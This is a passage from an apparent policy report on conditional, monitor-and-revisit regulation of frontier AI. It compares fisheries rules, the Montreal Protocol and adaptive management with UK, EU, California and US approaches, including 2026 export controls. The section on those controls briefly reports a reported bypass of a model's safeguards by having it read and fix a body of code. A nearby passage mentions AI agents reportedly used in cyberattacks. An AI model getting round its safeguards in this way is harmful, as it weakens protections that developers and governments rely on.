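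Tuna cross borders, so the tuna commissions are a closer match for AI, where several governments would have to restrain themselves together. In 2008 scientists advised the commission for Atlantic tuna to allow a catch of no more than 15,000 tonnes of eastern bluefin. Its member governments were not bound by this advice and set the limit at 22,000. In 2011 the commission for southern bluefin tuna instead adopted a formula for setting the catch. It estimated the stock at about 5 percent of its original size then, and at about 20 percent by 2020. Better policing of illegal catches probably contributed to the recovery too. The Atlantic commission adopted a formula for bluefin in 2022.

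A rule can fail even when everyone follows it if the measurement it relies on is wrong. In 2008, scientists thought that cod in the Gulf of Maine were recovering, and managers set catches accordingly. The next assessment, in 2011, showed far fewer fish, and the stock was still in trouble even though everyone had followed the procedure.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, before scientists had fully established what was destroying it. The original text required developed countries only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main refrigerant and aerosol gases responsible, by the end of the century. It also required the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. These panels now cover the science, environmental effects, and the technology and economics of substitutes.

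Adding a new chemical to the protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To cut a listed chemical faster, the parties can make an adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can decide for everyone. The adjustment takes effect about six months after formal notice, without ratification. The parties used this procedure to tighten the target from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996.

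The protocol is closer to a review clause than to an if-then commitment, because no finding by the panels triggers a cut automatically. It worked without a precise trigger because the parties met regularly, the evidence arrived on schedule, and acting on it required much less than a new treaty. The protocol also made joining attractive, since members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1991 a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching away from these chemicals.

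Independent measurement also helped. In 2018 US government scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries' own reports implied that almost nobody was making it. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

### What AI has in common with fish and ozone

In the successful cases, someone other than the regulated companies measured the danger on a regular schedule. The response came in steps, so a slightly worse number led to a slightly lower catch limit or an earlier phase-out date. The doctors' formula, by contrast, eventually required a 21 percent cut all at once. Those who bore the cost in the successful cases also stood to gain, since fishing crews could expect more fish later and chemical companies could sell the substitutes.

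AI has some of these advantages. A handful of developers build the leading models, so they should be easier to monitor than thousands of boats. Responses could also come in steps, from a limited release to a withdrawal. But experts agree much less on how to measure a model's danger than on how to estimate crab numbers. A developer that holds back may also lose its customers to a rival for good, because it has no equivalent of a recovered stock to return to.

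AI also advances much faster. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would double about 13 times in the four years between ozone assessments. An AI agreement that copied the Montreal Protocol would therefore fail if it kept the same timetable.

These comparisons come from a few well-known cases. Countries that adopt strict catch rules also tend to have capable scientists and honest inspectors, who are responsible for some of the success.

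### What research on adaptive management found

For decades, US agencies that manage land, water and wildlife have approved projects while promising to monitor the effects and change course if they are worse than expected. The agencies call this adaptive management, and research on it is the closest thing to a track record for monitor-and-revisit policies.

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) surveyed US health, safety and environmental rules and found few programmes that both revise their rules when new knowledge appears and work to produce that knowledge. One was the national air quality standards, which the Environmental Protection Agency must review every five years with a scientific committee. The agency has often missed that deadline, but the law lets citizens sue. After the American Lung Association did so, a court in 1994 ordered the agency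 to finish an overdue review of the standard for airborne particles. The review led to the first US standard for fine particles in 1997.

Nie and Schultz (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, studied a stricter form of the promise, in which an agency commits in advance to specific actions if monitoring shows a specific result. They argue that such triggers make adaptive management more transparent and easier to enforce. But agencies have a reason to avoid them, because opponents can sue over a specific promise. California's fines for breaking a safety framework give AI companies the same incentive to avoid specific promises.

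*Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (Fischman and Ruhl, 2016) analyses every federal court opinion on adaptive management plans published up to the start of 2015. The judges most often found fault with plans that lacked clear objectives, monitoring thresholds, or defined actions once a threshold was met. Fischman and Ruhl call such plans "AM-lite". The sample leans towards bad plans, since people rarely sue over good ones, but it shows which omissions judges will not accept.

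A 2007 court case in California is a clear warning for AI policy. The federal government had approved the operation of large water pumps, relying partly on a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small fish that the pumps can kill. The plan set numerical triggers. When one was reached, a group of biologists had to meet and could recommend changes to the pumping, but senior managers could reject their recommendations. The judge ruled that the government could not rely on the plan to protect the fish, because the plan guaranteed meetings and recommendations but no action.

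The judge could intervene because the Endangered Species Act required the government to ensure that the pumps would not jeopardize the species. Most promises to revisit AI policy have no such statute behind them. If a ministry says it will reconsider and then does not, usually nobody has the right to sue. Even where people can sue, US judges defer to agencies on many questions and often only send a plan back for more work.

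### Devices that bind

Someone who wants a promise to be kept can increase the penalty for breaking it or take the decision away from the person who will be tempted. The table shows five ways to do this.

| Device | An example from elsewhere | A possible AI version | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic default | US military bases on an independent commission's list close unless Congress rejects the whole list | A model that meets the trigger stays off the market until a regulator approves its protections | Legislators vote to suspend it |
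| Duty to act or explain | The US transportation secretary must answer each recommendation from the accident investigation board within 90 days and justify any refusal | The minister must order the protections within 30 days or publish reasons for refusing | The reasons become a formality |
| Independent decision-maker | Judges enforce a constitution that politicians can't easily change | The testing institute, rather than the minister, starts the response | Politicians replace its director or cut its budget |
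| Money set aside | Coal companies post a bond before they mine and lose it if they do not restore the land | A developer posts a bond and loses it if it releases a model without the promised protections | The bond is small compared with the profit |
| Conditional promise | The Montreal Protocol took effect only when countries with two thirds of CFC consumption had joined | Each developer or government holds back if the others do | Nobody can check whether the others have held back |

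An automatic default works best when few people would gain from suspending it. Congress never blocked a list of base closures in five rounds between 1988 and 2005. Each list hurt some districts but spared most, and members had to accept or reject it as a whole. Congress repeatedly suspended scheduled cuts to Medicare doctors' fees, which hurt somebody in every district. An AI default would probably be more likely to hold if it stopped a model before release, when only the developer would lose out, than if it withdrew a model people already relied on.

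Medicare also has a harsher default than the doctors' formula. If its hospital trust fund runs out, which the trustees expect in 2033, the law requires an automatic spending cut of 11 percent, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Medicare Trustees' Report* (2026). Congress has never let the fund run out, according to Healthcare Dive's coverage of the same report. The prospect of an immediate cut to hospital payments may lead Congress to act when sixteen warnings have not, although it could still fail to act before 2033.

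Independent judges are the oldest of these devices. In an encyclopedia entry on Kydland, David Henderson suggests seeing the US Constitution and the courts that enforce it as an answer to the credibility problem. The American and British AI testing institutes have no power comparable to that of the courts.

The most common excuse for not acting is that a rival would go ahead anyway. Karnofsky's escape clause releases a company from its commitment if less careful rivals catch up, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. A conditional promise, which takes effect only when others make and keep the same one, removes this excuse, provided each side can see what the others are doing.

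Otto Barten, head of the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in *Time* magazine in November 2024. Governments would agree now to halt the most dangerous training if evaluators judged that humanity was close to losing control of AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and works out a version in more detail. Developers training models above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

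Governments could sign the treaty while disagreeing about the danger, which is the advantage Karnofsky claimed for if-then commitments. The treaty would also give the testers the authority they now lack. But "unacceptable" is as open to argument as "significant", so the parties would have to define it in advance. They would also need to verify that nobody was training in secret, and even then a government could withdraw when the pause began to harm its interests. The Montreal Protocol discouraged withdrawal by restricting trade with countries outside it. An AI treaty could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips, but only if the main chip-producing countries took part.

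### The case for keeping discretion

If a rule is binding, any mistakes in it are binding too. If Congress had been unable to override Medicare's formula for paying doctors, the formula would have forced deep cuts that almost nobody in either party defended by the end. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* makes a related point using the example of a river that seldom floods. Under a strict rule against bailouts, officials would have to abandon the innocent victims of a flood that nobody expected, and surprises are more common in AI policy than in flood control.

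In the developer example, society loses 30 with discretion. Under the binding rule, it loses 4 if the developer prepares and 50 if the developer does not and the minister has to withdraw the model. The rule is better as long as the chance of an unprepared developer is below about 57 percent, since 0.43 × 4 + 0.57 × 50 is roughly 30. That chance should be well below 57 percent if developers understand the rule and can comply with it. If the trigger is so unclear that most developers fail to prepare, discretion is better.

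Officials can also keep some discretion while the commitment still counts for something. A minister might be allowed to publish reasons and then suspend the response for 60 days, with an independent body deciding on any extension. This would allow for false alarms and badly chosen thresholds. A determined government could still avoid responding, but each suspension would be visible and would have to end or be renewed in public.

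### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026, unlike with Medicare, the US government responded within days to a trigger that nobody outside it had seen. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June to set up the voluntary testing framework, disclaims any power to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define the models it covered. A June commentary in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, called the planned government benchmark a sturdy foundation but said the administration had undermined it by refusing to make the review binding.

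Ten days later the government used another method, export controls. Anthropic had just publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of its more capable Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a directive that barred every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. It responded by switching both off for all customers. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

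The two sides disagree about the reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. A senior official told Fox Business that the cause was the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw sound minor, and the official in making the company sound careless. Without a published threshold, outsiders have no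 standard for judging either account.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode lasted 18 days. If the bypass was dangerous, the government had a shorter decision lag than almost any written trigger would, but if it was not, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product because of a false alarm.

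Egan (2026), who has been a legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer described the result as an arbitrary system that acts after the fact, and suspected that the administration was pursuing its existing feud with Anthropic. The Defense Department had been fighting the company in court, which makes the suspicion plausible but does not prove it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

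The threat changed other developers' behaviour in advance, as Kydland and Prescott would predict. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it released the model more widely after officials approved this in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day as the limited release, concluded that the voluntary programme was in practice compulsory preapproval. But a developer can build a specific protection only if it knows which one the government wants, so when the standard is unpublished, its safest preparation is to stay on good terms with the White House.

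Four months later the rules were no clearer. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) could not even tell whether the unpublished framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, the UK institute could lose its early access.

Conner's Center for American Progress article proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose any restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. The doctors' formula is a reason to be careful about letting Congress overturn restrictions, because a popular model would have defenders in every district. A time limit carries less risk. For example, an emergency order could lapse after 30 days unless the government published a threshold and showed that the model had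 crossed it. Under that rule, officials could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but they would have had to justify the order by mid-July to keep the models offline.

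## Putting review dates and conditional rules into law

A government that wants to wait can promise to legislate later, pass a rule whose start date depends on a condition, schedule reviews of the law, or give officials the power to act on what they find. Governments have recently tried or considered all four for AI, but none has yet written a complete conditional policy into law.

### The British promise to legislate later

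British politicians were putting off AI legislation well before ChatGPT. In 2016, a Commons committee worried about bias in AI systems but judged that further study should come before regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, such as those for competition and data protection, which would apply five general principles within their own fields. The government thought it "premature" to make specific rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

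Sunak explained the deferral that October, shortly before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, he asked how a government could legislate sensibly for a technology it did not yet fully understand. But he also said companies should not be "marking their own homework", and he turned a government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test their models. The institute had £100 million, far more than its American counterpart. Unlike many deferrals, Britain's therefore included a working body to monitor AI.

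In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024), UK ministers promised to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". They accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation "once understanding of risk has matured", but argued that acting before they understood the risks and the right protections would sacrifice some of the benefits of AI and leave the country unable to adapt. The new duties would apply to the small number of companies developing highly capable general-purpose models.

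The law firm Travers Smith, in *The UK's approach to AI regulation*, quotes a passage from the same document that comes closer to a trigger. It says voluntary measures might be "deemed incommensurate to the risk" if the models kept improving at the same rate. Ministers did not explain who would make that judgement or on what evidence. The closest thing to a deadline was for a progress report. *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, told clients to expect an update on the proposed duties by the end of 2024.

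### What would have counted as enough understanding

The government's February 2024 promise is hard to apply because it covers several different cases and leaves ministers to judge each one by their own confidence. The government wanted to understand both the risks and the protections, which are separate tests. Officials might be certain that a model can help hackers but not know which legal duty would prevent this. Their understanding could also mature because years of testing showed that the danger was small.

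Ministers could have been more specific, using the staff and risk categories they already had. During 2023 their department had grown from around 20 people working on AI to over 160, and it sorted AI risks into societal harms, misuse and autonomy (which it had earlier called loss of control). For each category, ministers could have named one finding by the institute that would oblige them to publish a draft bill within six months. For misuse, the finding might have been that a model could take over a simulated company network without human help. These triggers would have been rough, and later ministers could have revised them and published their reasons, but anyone could have checked whether the government had kept its word.

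Several events in 2026 would plausibly have met such a test. The institute found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). AI agents built by US companies also reportedly carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Yet a minister who preferred to wait could answer that nobody knows which law would have prevented these attacks, and the 2024 wording would also support that answer.

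### The bill that did not come

In opposition, Labour criticised this approach. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man", and the party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise did not depend on how well anyone understood the risks. After Labour won the July election, its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, again mentioned legislation for the most powerful models. A year later there was still no bill. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from the United States. Kyle, by then technology secretary, spoke of the need for humility towards companies that outspent the British state on innovation.

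By September 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister, and a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). This committed the government to less than the February 2024 response had. Within weeks the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier model there. A lawyer whom Breese quotes called this an overstatement. Developers that train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners, but they are not forbidden to train.

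Narayan then chose a narrower route. In a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan wrote that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks and was considering additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). That bill, then in the House of Lords, protects essential services such as health, energy and water. The government tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow.

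*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the same amendment as much broader. According to Smith, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers run tests, and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could come within the bill's scope if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced so broad a power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. The two descriptions are compatible, since a clause can have a modest purpose and wide wording. The amendment is partly another deferral, because how much it would restrict anyone depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write. But ministers could make those regulations much faster than Parliament could pass a new act.

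On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and it listed ten gaps. Some of these gaps correspond to missing parts of the seven-part checklist. Nobody has defined acceptable risks, so there is no threshold. The institute has no legal right to see a model, so a developer can refuse the monitor access. Nobody has the power to restrict or halt a deployment, so there is no response. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

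The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, answered on 6 December. He rejected a new law on frontier AI and said that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive. The main reasons, Constantin reports, were that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Officials also feared that a new regulator might cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models.

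This reason for waiting differs from the one ministers gave in 2024, under which better evidence of danger would eventually have led to a law. Now such evidence might not lead to one, because a country that expects AI-assisted cyberattacks has a greater need for the best models for its own defence. Reynolds's objection would lose its force if other countries passed similar laws, or if developers kept supplying a country that had one. The institute's tests cannot establish whether either would happen.

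Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI as evidence that regulation reduces access to AI models. The research found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain the UK figure. The difference of four percentage points is a crude estimate of the effect of the EU's stricter rules. Developers might treat Britain more harshly than the EU because Britain is a smaller market. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, takes the opposite view from Reynolds and says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

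Both sides can use the institute's position to support their case. In October Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with the developers and the US government to "retain access" to models before release, and that the institute was now evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If access takes weeks of diplomacy to keep, a clumsy law could endanger it. But a developer or a foreign government could also end the arrangement at any time, which makes it an unreliable basis for a policy that depends on the institute noticing danger.

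### The EU's conditional start date

The EU began to reconsider the timing of its AI Act after passing it. The act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls critical infrastructure, to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models, were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses and a year later for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

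Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies were behind schedule in writing them. In November 2025 the European Commission responded by proposing a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, under which the duties would start once the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were available. Makers of job-screening software and similar systems would then have six months to comply, and makers of regulated products would have twelve. Even without that decision, the duties would start no later than a backstop date, which was 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

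This was a conditional rule with a named decision-maker and a fixed consequence. Its condition was whether the paperwork was ready, not how much danger there was, so a wave of harm from hiring software would not have brought the duties forward. Because companies help write the standards, the rule also gave any company that disliked the duties a reason to prolong the drafting, although the backstop limited what it could gain by doing so.

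The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both dropped the condition in the negotiating positions they adopted in March 2026 and made the backstops the start dates. The final law keeps those dates. Both institutions mainly wanted certainty. Under the Commission's version, a company could not have known when its duties would begin until six months beforehand, and a company or a campaign group could have disputed whether there was "enough" guidance.

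The legislators gave up little by choosing a fixed date over a conditional one. Under the conditional rule, the duties for job-screening software would have started six months after a Commission decision, or on the backstop date if that came first. A decision after 2 June 2027 would therefore have changed nothing, and a decision in January 2027 would have started the duties in July 2027, five months before the date the legislators chose. They gave up the chance of a few months' earlier protection, and companies got a date they could plan for. The case for a condition would have been stronger if the possible start dates had been years apart, or if the condition had depended on something more important than the progress of standards.

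Legislators can still change a fixed date. The EU has moved this one once, and Colorado postponed its own AI law and then replaced it. But European legislators had to vote for the delay. If the EU institutions had failed to agree before August 2026, the high-risk duties would have started on the original date, whether or not anyone was ready. In Britain, the same failure to agree leaves developers with no new duties, and no minister has to defend a vote.

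### Review duties in the AI Act

The AI Act also requires the Commission to keep looking at the law itself. Article 112, as the EU adopted it in 2024, sets several timetables:

| What the Commission must review | When |
|---|---|
| The list of banned AI practices and the list of high-risk uses | Every year |
| Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources | By August 2028 |
| Whether to add new areas of high-risk use, or change the transparency rules and the system of supervision | By August 2028, then every four years |
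| The act as a whole, including how well it is enforced | By August 2029, then every four years |

The Commission must report its findings to the Parliament and the Council and propose amendments "if necessary", but no specific finding would require it to propose any. Article 112 is therefore a review clause of the kind described earlier, which sets dates for review but no threshold for action.

The EU AI Act's review clause is more useful than most because the Commission can make some of the changes itself. It may add a use to the high-risk list if the use falls within an area the act already covers and is at least as risky as those on the list. It may also change the 10²⁵-operation threshold for general-purpose models. Either change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which they can extend by another three. An annual review that finds a problem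 with the list or the threshold could therefore lead to a new rule within a year.

The list of banned practices is harder to change because that takes ordinary legislation. The review clause left additions optional, and the first one followed a public outcry rather than a scheduled review. The outcry, in January 2026, was over users of xAI's Grok chatbot who had made sexualised images of real people. Legislators used the Digital Omnibus negotiations to ban AI tools that produce such images without consent. This was much easier than passing a separate law because the Omnibus was already on its way through the institutions.

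### California's yearly update

California's review clause originated in Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which they published in June 2025, advised the state to build in ways to adapt any threshold over time, both by revising the number and by replacing what it measures if a better measure appeared. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains the review clause.

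SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework. A start-up with revenue of $400 million and a model trained with 10²⁷ operations would have lighter duties, however dangerous the model was.

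By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether the definitions are simple to apply and match federal or international ones where possible. It must also consider whether companies can tell before they start training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this.

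These requirements are sensible, but they favour the existing measures. A developer knows its revenue and planned training compute in advance, but learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. So the department would struggle to recommend a definition based on dangerous capabilities, even if it had evidence that compute had become a poor guide. The legislature's criteria will make it hard to follow the California report's advice to replace the measure when necessary.

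The clause also requires the department to review only who counts as a frontier developer, not what frontier developers must do. The department therefore doesn't have to consider whether California should be told about stolen model weights before the theft leads to a death, a gap described earlier. It can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass a bill to change even the 10²⁶ figure, whereas the European Commission could change its equivalent without new legislation.

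Still, an annual report gives legislators a regular occasion to reopen the law with new evidence, some of it from the reporting duties described earlier. In their November 2026 study of how to implement SB 53, Singer and colleagues write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They expect it to need changes if AI takes over AI research completely, and they warn that choices California makes now, such as how detailed a company's framework must be, will shape its approach for years. One member of their writing group has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report, now works at Anthropic.

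The state also recommended mandatory standards in November 2026. Adopting them would be a bigger change than any the review clause requires the department to consider, and would turn a law about disclosure into one about conduct. In Casper and colleagues' terms, California would be moving from process rules to substantive rules, which would test their argument that process rules produce the evidence for substantive ones.

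### Powers to act on a finding

The remaining option is for lawmakers to decide now who may restrict a model and on what grounds, and to have the restriction imposed only if someone finds a problem. The EU's AI Office already has such a power over general-purpose models, but in the United States it exists only in proposals.

Some proposals would require testing without specifying what should happen if the results are alarming. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers put their most advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would later send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The department would be a strong monitor, with the legal access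 that the British institute lacks. But if a system in the programme did alarmingly well on a test of weapons knowledge, Congress would have to decide how to respond, which might take years.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but he would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing, and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A developer that had a much stronger model than before would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

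The wait is the most original part because it applies to a company's use of its own model, while the US federal testing framework and most of SB 53 concern release. Sixty days would also be long enough for one team to check for three dangers in turn, unlike the federal framework's 30 days.

The wait would slow development only modestly. At the pace METR reports, time horizons grow by nearly half in 60 days and by about three quarters in 90. A developer could spend the wait improving its products or using its older models for research, so its next model would probably be delayed by less than the full wait. A statute would also have to define "much stronger". If it used a score, developers could avoid the wait by releasing a series of slightly stronger models, unless the law compared each new model with the last one that had gone through the wait.

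David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The objection has some merit, because resident evaluators and formal risk assessments cost a small developer proportionally more than they cost Anthropic, and a compulsory wait would restrain rivals who are less inclined to hold back. But the power to block training would apply to Anthropic too, and the government had forced it to withdraw two models five months earlier. The objection is a good reason to exempt developers far from the frontier and to have someone other than the leading companies write the tests.

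Others think Amodei asks for too little. Constantin reports that Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, told the BBC in December that AI training should pause. On this view, a government that waits for a finding about each model relies on tests that may miss the danger and has to win the case for acting again with each model. A pause would avoid both problems, but governments would need to agree on it and verify it, and they would give up whatever the paused models could have contributed.

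A third objection, prompted by the June 2026 export controls, is that an administration with the power to block "risky" training can call a company's training risky because it dislikes the company. Parliament faces the same problem with the amendment to the British cyber bill. Such a power would also need the safeguards suggested after the June episode, such as published reasons, a right to go to court and a time limit on emergency orders.

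### Whether legislatures have adopted if-then rules

The table compares the four approaches part by part. For the EU, it shows the start date the Commission proposed in 2025, before legislators removed the condition.

| Part | UK promise of 2024 | EU proposal of 2025 | SB 53's yearly review | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | "Understanding of risk" | Standards and guidance available | Recent evidence and developments | Risk assessments and test results |
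| Threshold | Ministers feel confident | The Commission finds the support adequate | None | Training is risky, or a model is much stronger |
| Monitor | The AI Safety Institute, with voluntary access | The Commission | The Department of Technology | Outside testers and resident evaluators |
| Response | Duties for a few developers | High-risk duties start | A recommendation | A block on training, or a wait |
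| Actor with authority | Parliament | The Commission | The legislature, which need not respond | The federal government |
| Deadline | None for a bill | December 2027 and August 2028 | Every 1 January, for the report only | 60 to 90 days for the wait |
| Written record | Published reasons for waiting | Published proposal | Annual report | Up to the statute |

The EU proposal was the most complete of the four, but its indicator was the least related to danger. Only Amodei's outline requires or allows the government to act in response to what a model can do, and no legislature has passed it.

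In 2026, Karnofsky and a critic of his approach debated whether this pattern amounts to a failure. The critic, who wants governments to slow AI down, said legislators had shown more interest in direct measures, such as liability for harm and moratoriums on building data centres, than in conditional ones. The critic had seen no credible proposal for a government if-then rule, and thought that nobody had worked out how to connect capability evaluations to lawmaking and that only compute thresholds had much chance of becoming law. The critic didn't count the EU's AI Act as a conditional rule either, because its duties apply to every frontier developer as soon as they take effect.

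Karnofsky replied that attempts to slow AI directly had made no progress. He had seen compute thresholds that triggered reporting, but almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. He thought that testing for dangerous capabilities and adopting matching protections had changed how companies behave. He also saw significant elements of the approach in SB 53 and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The critic accepted that direct measures had made limited progress, but doubted that if-then commitments would contribute much to future regulation.

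They were partly arguing about different things. The critic is right if an if-then rule means that legislators choose a dangerous capability and attach a government response to it. None of the laws in this section contains such a rule. The AI Act comes closest, because it places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities". But it defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced existing models, not by what would be dangerous, and in practice it presumes that a model has them based on its training compute.

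Karnofsky is right if the term also covers laws that make companies write their own if-then rules. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities and the protections they apply, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. Developers that sign the EU code agree to define levels of risk and to proceed with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. In both cases the legislature enforces the form of the commitment but lets the company choose its content. A developer in California can change a threshold it finds inconvenient, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

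## An audit of the 2024 US decision not to restrict open model weights

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department what the government should do about powerful open-weight models. NTIA, answering for the department, invited public comments in February 2024 and received 332. That July it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which advised against restricting the models for the time being and described how officials should monitor them. The description is detailed enough for an auditor to check whether each part was carried out.

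### The three options

NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, the chapter that compares the choices, begins with the option of restricting open weights. The government could ban the publication of certain weights, require a license for it, use export controls, or make developers widen access in stages. Such restrictions would make it harder for criminals and rival states to adapt the models, but they would also hamper outside researchers and might drive talent and investment abroad. The danger would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publication.

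The second option was to keep evaluating the models while building the capacity to respond. NTIA expected this to give the government time to hire staff and to allow more targeted rules later. It warned that the work would be expensive and, if done badly, would do little to reduce the risks.

The third option was to accept openness, or to promote it through subsidies and government purchasing. This would burden developers least, but the government would learn less about the risks. If a model created a new biological or cyber threat, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use the model.

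NTIA recommended the second option because it found too little evidence about the marginal risks of open release to justify restrictions or permanently rule them out. It also argued that a ban would cut off the evidence officials needed, which resembles Gans's argument about learning from use. But NTIA conceded that, without better research and monitoring, the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after developers had built or released the dangerous models, so its recommendation made sense only if officials got early warning.

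### What NTIA asked officials to do

NTIA's *Recommendations* divides the work into collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. To collect evidence, officials would test leading closed models, pay for outside research, and set criteria for which models need a test before their developers publish the weights. They would also keep a portfolio of possible risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each, and policies that might help. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its environment, or social, such as how easily people can buy a dangerous material.

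Officials would evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with their thresholds and tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones. NTIA wanted the government to hire social scientists and lawyers for this as well as engineers. Officials could then restrict access to a model or reduce the harm elsewhere, for instance by controlling materials or improving email filters. NTIA expected the second approach to be the most effective in many cases.

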